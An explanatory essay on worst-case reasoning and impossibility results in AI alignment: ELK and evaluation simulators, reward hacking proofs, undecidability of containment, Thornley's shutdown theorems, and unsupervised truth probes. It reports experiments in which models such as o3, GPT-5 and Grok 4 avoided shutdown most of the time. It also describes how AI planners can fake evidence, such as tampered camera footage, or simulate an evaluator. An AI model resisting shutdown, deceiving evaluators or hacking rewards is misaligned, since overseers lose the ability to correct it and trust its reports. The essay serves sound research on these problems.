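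In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's version of the simplex method visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2d sides but 2ᵈ corners. With 50 variables and 100 limits, visiting them all takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or roughly 36 years at a million steps a second.

People kept using simplex anyway, and they were right to. Tim Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) treats the case as a famous failure of worst-case analysis. Judged by worst-case running time alone, the better choice is the ellipsoid method, the first linear programming algorithm with a polynomial guarantee, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. In practice, the ellipsoid method can't compete with simplex. According to *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), simplex is still an essential part of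 all linear programming software.

It took decades to explain why. Researchers proved in the 1970s and 1980s that simplex is fast on average over random inputs, but real problems aren't random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, which they first presented in 2001:

smoothed cost = maximum over inputs A of the average running time on (A + random noise of size σ)

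In smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the input, and random noise of size σ is then added to its numbers. This approaches worst-case analysis as σ shrinks to zero, and average-case analysis when σ is so large that the noise swamps the input. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time, so although slow inputs exist, a small random change usually makes them fast to solve.

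Their first bound grew with the 86th power of the number of limits n, so doubling n multiplied it by about 10²⁶. That is polynomial, but it hardly explains why the software is fast. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, brought the number of steps down to about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4), which changes little when n doubles. Smoothed analysis may still not be the right explanation. For example, most of the numbers in a real linear program are zeros, and adding noise to all of them produces a problem unlike any that people solve. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* instead models the techniques used in real software.

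In November 2026 OpenAI published a much stronger counterexample, disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture put a polynomial bound on the number of edges needed to get from any corner of such a solid to any other. Without that bound, no version of simplex that moves only between exact corners can be fast on every input, however it chooses its edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks this has little practical relevance. The smallest example in the proof apparently has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real software doesn't stick to exact corners. One of its tricks is to shift the problem's limits slightly at random, and she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex runs in polynomial time when it does this.

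Both counterexamples were correct, but neither was a reason to stop using the software. The second applies to a simplified description of simplex that leaves out an important trick. This is a problem for Christiano's reply about complexity, because simplex fails in the simplified version and works in real software partly because of the added complexity. Still, the demand for a worst-case guarantee was productive because it led to interior-point methods, which have a polynomial guarantee and, as Spielman and Teng note in *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms*, perform much better in practice than the guarantee suggests.

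### When something is searching for the failure

Users of simplex can rely on slow inputs being rare because nobody is trying to find them. If a company solved linear programs for anonymous customers, a hostile customer could repeatedly send it Klee–Minty cubes.

Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes how cryptographers design a code as though an eavesdropper reads every message, even though most messages have none. A code that survives this assumption also works under milder ones. The rarity of a weakness offers little protection when someone is looking for it.

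The same is true of Christiano's camera story. Suppose one plan in a billion produces fake footage that people would rate above anything real. A system that picked plans at random would almost never choose one of these. A planner that examines ten billion plans and takes the one with the highest predicted rating has about a 99.995% chance of finding at least one such fake. This requires no intent to deceive, because the planner is built to search for high ratings.

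Shlegeris argues that researchers, himself included, have confused an AI that works against them with the training process that produces it. Gradient descent is not an adversary. If half the networks it might find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half, and the existence of dangerous ones doesn't show that training will produce one. Once a misaligned AI exists, though, blocking most of its ways past a safety check achieves little if it can find the rest.

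Many of the ELK counterexamples concern what training would produce, so by this argument they need to show that the bad reporter is likely, not just possible. Some include an argument that the human simulator is simpler than the honest reporter, which is a reason to expect the simulator if training favors simple solutions. That depends on what training actually favors, which experiments can investigate.

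Wei Dai, who has worked in both cryptography and alignment, wrote that the comparison between them made him much more pessimistic about alignment, since practical cryptographic systems can fail even when they have security proofs. Christiano suspected that most such failures involve attacks that the proof never covered and that a theorist could have described in advance. He also questioned the comparison, because alignment is more about not creating the adversary in the first place.

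### What one failure costs, and whether anyone would notice

Simplex also does little harm when it fails. Average performance is a good guide only when users can recover from the failures, and they can recover from a slow run. Suppose one run in a hundred takes a hundred times as long as usual. The average run then takes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times as long, which is annoying but tolerable. If each of a hundred deployments instead carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

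Christiano's worry about AI is of the second kind. He told Filan that once AI systems do most of the world's work, people may become unhappy with the results but find that the systems have taken over the means of replacing those systems. For a chatbot that gives a bad answer to a recipe question, the first calculation is more accurate, and a counterexample is just a bug to fix.

Even a minor failure can do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Users notice when the simplex algorithm runs slowly, so decades with few complaints are good evidence that slow inputs are rare. But successful camera tampering produces the same footage as a safe diamond, so a long record of good footage would look the same whether or not the method was working. Christiano told Filan that his default picture of failure is a gradual drift in which people understand less and less of what is happening, like a rich man whose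 subordinates accept his instructions but never get anything done for him. In a case like that, a method may seem to work in practice only because nobody has found a way to check.

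## What do impossibility theorems in alignment rule out?

ARC's contest left open whether every ELK method must fail. An impossibility theorem can settle such a question for a whole class of methods, including ones nobody has invented yet.

### How computer scientists got past a proof

A theorem about computer networks is good practice for reading impossibility theorems in alignment. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof about consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value, such as whether a bank transfer went through. The computers communicate only by messages, which can take any length of time to arrive, and one computer may crash. A computer that has received nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. It may wait forever if it waits for a message, but if it goes ahead without one, the slow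 computer may have settled on a different value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that every deterministic protocol that never produces disagreement has at least one possible run in which the computers never decide.

The proof covers only deterministic protocols, in which the same messages in the same order always lead to the same actions. It also assumes that message delays have no upper limit. It shows that a protocol can get stuck but doesn't show that this happens often, since it requires messages to arrive in a very unlucky order.

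Designers could therefore drop either assumption. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or, responding to an early version of the proof, let the computers flip coins, so the probability that they run forever is zero. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer assumed that delays eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows when. Their protocols never produce disagreement, and they reach a decision once delays stay below the limit. Many of today's databases depend on a similar assumption.

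An assumption that makes the designer's job easier makes an impossibility theorem stronger. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson allowed only one crash, so their result also applies to networks where five computers may crash. They also required protocols to be deterministic, which makes the designer's job harder, and Ben-Or avoided the impossibility by dropping that requirement.

Lynch later described how she and her colleagues alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they got stuck. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might be possible. Christiano similarly alternates between methods and stories about how they could fail, though his stories rarely end in a proof.

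### A diagram of the ELK problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an impossibility proof for one class of ELK methods. It uses causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. In these diagrams, variables are joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the world, others are the AI's decisions, and one is the reward it gets in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI observes that variable before it decides.

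In one example, an AI learns to label code as correct or incorrect. Y is the truth about a piece of code, and D is the AI's answer. A human engineer reads the code and reaches a verdict E, and the AI earns a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 if it doesn't. The truth can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict, because developers can't base rewards on facts they don't observe.

The diagram also specifies the probability of each value of a variable given its causes. Changing some of these probabilities represents a change in the data distribution, such as a switch from ordinary code to code written to hide a bug. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable on a set of such distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on all of them.

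They define an answer as truthful if D equals Y. An answer is honest if it is the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the AI has observed:

honest answer = the value y that maximizes P(Y = y | observations) in the AI's model

A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his mistake comes entirely from his own bad model of the linesmen.

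Developers want AIs to be honest, but usually nobody can read an AI's beliefs well enough to reward honesty. Developers can instead reward true answers where they can check them. Friedl and colleagues show that rewarding truth in place of honesty does no harm if the AI is capable enough and its observations settle the question. Their argument builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt: an AI that performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model. Such an AI's best guess on such questions will be right, so the honest answer is also the true one.

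### What happens when the engineer is wrong

Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer the evaluator would give. An evaluation simulator is a more general version of ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

A mistake is learnable if the evaluator's most likely verdict, given what the AI observes, differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer misses 70% of race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two processes run in an unlucky order. When the AI recognizes one, falsely answering "correct" has an expected reward of 0.7, while truthfully answering "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.3. If the engineer misses only 30%, and the AI can't predict which ones, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.7 and the theorem doesn't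 apply. Developers can therefore tolerate a fair amount of random error, but not a recognizable kind of bug that the evaluator usually misses.

The conclusion that failure must happen is narrower than it sounds. By the paper's definition, an AI that answers dishonestly only about race conditions still counts as dishonest. The theorem also assumes that the AI's answers affect only its reward, which is more realistic for a system that labels code than for one that runs a vault.

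In Theorem 5.2, the engineer no longer makes mistakes in labeling the training code. The engineer would still miss some bugs in code written to deceive, but the training data contain no such code. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and an AI that reports what the engineer would conclude (the evaluation simulator) therefore both get perfect scores in training, and their reports differ only on deceptive code. If the training strategy does not favor one robustly capable AI over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

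Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy "indifferent" between two AIs if, "for all the developers know", it could produce either one. Once they assume indifference, they only need to show that an evaluation simulator with perfect training scores exists, which takes a few lines. The proof gives no probabilities, so the "may" in their conclusion covers a strategy that produces a simulator once in a million runs as well as one that produces it every time.

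Because the definition depends on what developers know, even a strategy that always produced honest AIs would count as indifferent until somebody could show that it did. The theorem therefore limits what developers can conclude from training scores, but leaves open what training produces. The result is still useful because a perfect score on questions people can check could falsely reassure them about questions they can't.

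The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior can produce an honest AI with certainty. But training on behavior alone could still make honesty more or less likely. For example, gradient descent may favor simple solutions, which would help if honest reporting is simpler and hurt if ARC's argument about large predictors is right. The theorem doesn't address which is true.

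### Breaking the tie

A method that looks inside the AI could also favor one of the two candidates. Friedl and colleagues suggest, as future work, using interpretability to provide feedback, and nothing in Theorem 5.2 counts against it. The theorem strengthens the case for ARC's earlier suspicion that better data alone would not solve ELK.

The theorem doesn't show that looking inside a network will work. Most of the penalties in ARC's contest were attempts to break this same tie, and the breaker's counterexamples describe networks in which they would favor the wrong reporter. The theorem and the counterexamples therefore deal largely with different methods, and a researcher with a new proposal has to address both. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues have also proved that one way of searching activations for truth without labels is ambiguous.

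Developers could also try to improve the evaluator. The theorem applies only if the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside the training data, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer whose AI assistants caught every bug. Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they care about. Better evaluation could still reduce the number of questions on which the two AIs disagree, even if some always remain.

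Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which helps the designer by excluding ARC's case of a predictor that models a diamond as a pattern of atoms. This assumption strengthens the result, as the single crash does in the consensus proof, because the ambiguity remains even when the AI and the engineer mean the same thing by "correct".

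### Inferring what people want

Another approach to alignment is to have an AI watch what people do and work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to determine this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores what happens, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The AI observes the behavior p(R) and has to recover R. Any R fits the observed behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces that behavior.

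Suppose a man eats cake every evening. He might love cake and be good at getting what he wants, hate cake and be perfectly bad at getting what he wants, or want nothing and eat out of habit. These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching him for longer can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

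Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many fit, does not identify a person's preferences. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes a man who loves cake and chooses well turns it into one that describes a man who hates cake and chooses badly. The two programs are almost the same length, so simplicity gives no useful reason to pick one over the other. Explanations without any real preferences, such as pure habit, are among the simplest.

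Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complicated than these explanations. It would have to specify every human bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The pessimistic conclusion doesn't really depend on it, since a rule that can't distinguish a preference from its opposite is already useless for inferring preferences.

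Developers can get around the theorem by adding normative assumptions, which are claims about reasonable behavior that don't come from observation. For example, an AI could assume that people usually choose what they like over what they dislike. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time, and their judgments often agree, so the theorem doesn't prove that inferring what people want is hopeless. Asking people what they want still requires an assumption, because an answer is also behavior, and the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say. These assumptions seem modest, but developers have to choose them, and they can't learn from any amount of data whether they chose badly.

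### Proxy rewards

Developers who write or learn a reward function usually end up with a proxy, a rough substitute for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point instead of 0) but a lower true score (1 instead of 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any change that raises the proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms and at worst gives up the kitchen, so the owner is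 never worse off.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies under the same proxy:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now favors the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every randomized policy is available, any proxy is hackable in this way unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other, and a robot that can vary its probabilities freely can make that change.

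Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Restricting the robot to such a list therefore helps, but restricting it to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not.

This theorem is also about what may happen. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition counts some harmless cases. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. The proxy would count as hackable, but this kind of hacking would be harmless. They also conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Experiments are a better guide to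 how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues cite one in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings, although all nine proxies are presumably hackable by their definition.

One option is to define reward hacking less strictly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the optimized policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts reward hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base. By this definition, a robot that used to clean two rooms and now cleans the attic and the bedroom is not reward hacking. Developers can also limit how hard they optimize, or validate the resulting policy before deploying it, as Skalse and colleagues recommend.

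### Undecidable doesn't mean uncheckable

The broadest claims of impossibility come from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that nobody can build a reliable test for whether a superintelligent program will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

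A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether T stops.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A company needs to check only the program it wants to run. If we replace "harms people" with "prints the word hello", the same proof shows that nobody can build a perfect checker for that property either, yet programmers can easily write programs that provably don't print "hello".

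Researchers still use this kind of argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds partly on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, so the theorem applies to ordinary software such as web browsers as well as to superintelligence.

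Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, such as software for scheduling trains. But they think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the whole world as its input. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the proof doesn't support.

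Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but conclude that developers should build AI from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations. Whether its answers have a given property is therefore decidable in principle, by checking its answer to every possible input. For a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, this would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ checks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it can't be done in practice.

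Melo and colleagues more practically suggest checking each output as it appears. A judge program inspects the output, and if the output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default. This works for any model that is certain to stop. A language model running in a loop as an agent might not stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. They admit that the hard part is writing a judge that recognizes bad outputs. The ELK theorem is relevant here because a judge that cannot detect some bad outputs has the same weakness as the engineer.

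Undecidability seems the least informative of these results for alignment. The practical obstacles to verifying an AI are its size and the difficulty of defining harm, and computability theory doesn't measure either one.

### The shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) takes the opposite attitude to his own theorems, treating each assumption as a possible way to avoid their conclusions. He wants an AI that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. He uses "prefer" to mean only that an AI acts as though it wants one outcome more than another and reliably chooses accordingly.

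His first theorem shows that under six conditions, an AI will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it is pressed. Most of the conditions are mild. For instance, the AI has to think one step ahead and prefer better chances of better outcomes.

The second theorem shows how hard it is to carry out an obvious response, which is to build an AI that has no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley imagines an AI that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the AI is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, one extra fact on either side creates a preference. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs,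 and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to interfere with the button. A third theorem shows that the more patient an AI is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere.

Thornley then asked of each condition whether developers could train a useful AI to violate it, and whether that would keep the AI safe to shut down. In 2024 he found none for which both answers were clearly yes. The most promising one to violate was completeness, a condition of the second theorem. An AI with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes the AI prefer it.

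People often violate completeness. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, despite always preferring mint with chips to plain mint. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AIs to treat lives of different lengths the way this person treats pistachio and mint. The AI would prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, but no number of extra facts would make it choose a longer life over a shorter one. Developers would train it by reducing its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thornley and his coauthors found that this worked for simple AI agents.

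In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophic risk, and he thinks the proposed way around them sacrifices too much. He points out that the first theorem requires the AI not to care whether it has tampered with the button. An AI that respects people's wishes would care, at least once somebody had asked it to shut down. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might end badly. Thornley had considered training an aversion to tampering, but he doubts that developers could confirm it was strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that an AI needs this training only if it is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have warned it. They disagree about whether developers can count on an AI that has learned to respect a request, not about the mathematics.

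The method's drawback is easier to demonstrate. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's method to train agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. The agents did almost as well as possible on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares the coins collected with the most available in a game of that length. Thorstad objects that this measure ignores the value of a longer game. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 101, an agent that picks between them at random averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 101. There is no upper limit to this gap. Some of the loss is intended, since Thornley wants to avoid an AI that will do anything for a longer life. But the objection is stronger for routine upkeep, such as recharging a battery, which also lengthens a robot's working life.

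Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often real systems resist shutdown, and the evidence Thorstad reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models from 2025 a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. None of these tests involved a task that would have done serious harm if the model had continued.

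## Why did unsupervised probes fail to isolate truth?

Friedl and colleagues suggested that interpretability might help tell an honest AI from an evaluation simulator. The most direct way would be to read the truth from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe learns from known answers, but nobody has those for the questions that matter in ELK. An unsupervised probe would avoid this problem because it learns without labels.

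### Contrast-consistent search

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that few features in a language model other than truth would fit this pattern, so searching for a feature that does should find truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs only a list of yes-or-no questions.

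Researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", one text, x⁺, ends with "Yes" and the other, x⁻, ends with "No". They run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last word.

The two texts in a pair produce different activations because one is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one entry of the activations averages 7 for "Yes" texts and 2 for "No" texts. A pair with values of 8 and 1 then becomes +1 and −1, which removes the gap of 5 that came from the words.

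The probe computes w·x + b as usual, then squashes the total into a number p between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts w and b to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes one of them toward zero. If a probe outputs 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", the first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a first term of zero but a second term of 0.25. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025. To get an answer, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.75, which counts as a yes.

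A probe that outputs 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation has the same loss, 0.0025, as a probe that outputs the reverse, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, with their outputs adjusted so that they gave each answer half the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues then tried putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from unfamiliar text rather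 than from the wrong answers. The test is therefore weaker evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model's output is wrong.

An early sign of trouble in the paper was that a method without the CCS loss did almost as well. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This method uses no logic beyond the pairing itself, and it reached 70.1%. The consistency condition, which was the motivation for CCS, therefore added only about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. But the results fit equally well with both methods finding whatever feature is most prominent, which happened to be truth in these datasets.

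### A loss that any feature can satisfy

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so this probe answers yes. The two terms of the loss are (1 − 1)² and 0², so the loss is zero even though the answer is wrong.

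The second theorem from Farquhar and colleagues covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe outputs 0.8 and 0.3 for a question, and somebody wants the opposite answer. Replacing each output with one minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.7, and the first term is still 0.01. The original second term changes, but only because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Once they corrected this, the replacement left the loss unchanged. So for every probe and any chosen pattern of answers, another probe gives that pattern with the same corrected loss.

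Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can't use the number of letters unless the activations represent it linearly. Like the second ELK theorem, these results show that different solutions can have the same loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out what that is.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first tested probes on prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With the DeepMind model Chinchilla, the accuracy of every unsupervised method on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The PCA method identified the added word instead. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number also identified the word, with 100% accuracy.

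Ending a text with "Banana" is unrealistic, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated her view of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's view but did badly at predicting the review's own sentiment. One mention of her view was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, while a model trained to follow instructions needed several. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes might only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched, so the result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

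A third experiment removed that shortcut. Alice was now an anti-capitalist who avoided saying that any text was about a company, and the probes had to predict the topic of a new text before she answered. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA mostly classified the company texts correctly. This experiment was the most realistic of the three and had the most mixed results.

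A probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its training data, which tends to overstate accuracy, but their plots of the activations also show the reviews separating by sentiment, though less strongly than by the added word.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general. They were pessimistic mainly because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs are also mostly consistent, so a probe might still find the wrong person's beliefs even with more consistency conditions.

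### Negation, and what would count as a belief

A few months earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had tried CCS on simpler contrast pairs, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". On Meta's LLaMA 30B, one probe reached a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of only 57%. It output an average of 0.99 for the sentences without a negation and 0.01 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect the negation, which the normalization was supposed to remove. Exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation, so detecting it satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly.

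Training probes on labeled statements didn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a supervised probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. After training on statements about subjects such as animals and cities, it classified statements about scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions of those facts, its accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data raised this only to 53–60%. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in negated ones.

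They also argued more generally against relying on consistency. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, even for a compound claim such as "this is true and commonly believed". Suppose a model gives a statement a 0.9 chance of being true but only a 0.3 chance of being both true and commonly believed. The chance that it is false or not commonly believed is then 0.7. A probe that tracks the compound claim would output 0.3 and 0.7, which is as consistent as the 0.9 and 0.1 from a probe that tracks truth. Requiring the probe to obey the other laws of probability would rule out some properties, but far too few to leave only truth.

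Even an accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it could sometimes be wrong. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market, and who can therefore forecast the market very well by reversing his tips. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't what he believes, since he trades on his own predictions. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition, that the activations carry information about truth.

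Levinstein and Herrmann still leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word can't track the truth. An investor may care only about making money, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to do so. They think the question of whether language models have something similar is mostly one for experiments, and that better probes would help answer it.

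### The idea returns

In June 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al.), which Burns coauthored, revived the search for knowledge without human labels. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model (one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training). Researchers then train the model on those labels instead of using a probe.

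Each set of labels gets a score:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. For example, if four labels follow a concept the model has learned, it might give each one a probability of 0.9 based on the other three, and the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, each might get 0.5, for a sum of about −2.77. Labeling everything "true" is also very predictable, so the second part subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled correct.

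A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to check, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. So that it can recover from early mistakes, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does this less often as the search continues. The search needed only two to four steps per example on average.

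Wen and colleagues compared the accuracy of CCS and ICM with that of models trained on labels from an answer key or, for the last task, from people:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

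The researchers doubted these results because they seemed too good, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran everything again. A coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. When guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the people the researchers hired.

They then used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the comparison depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

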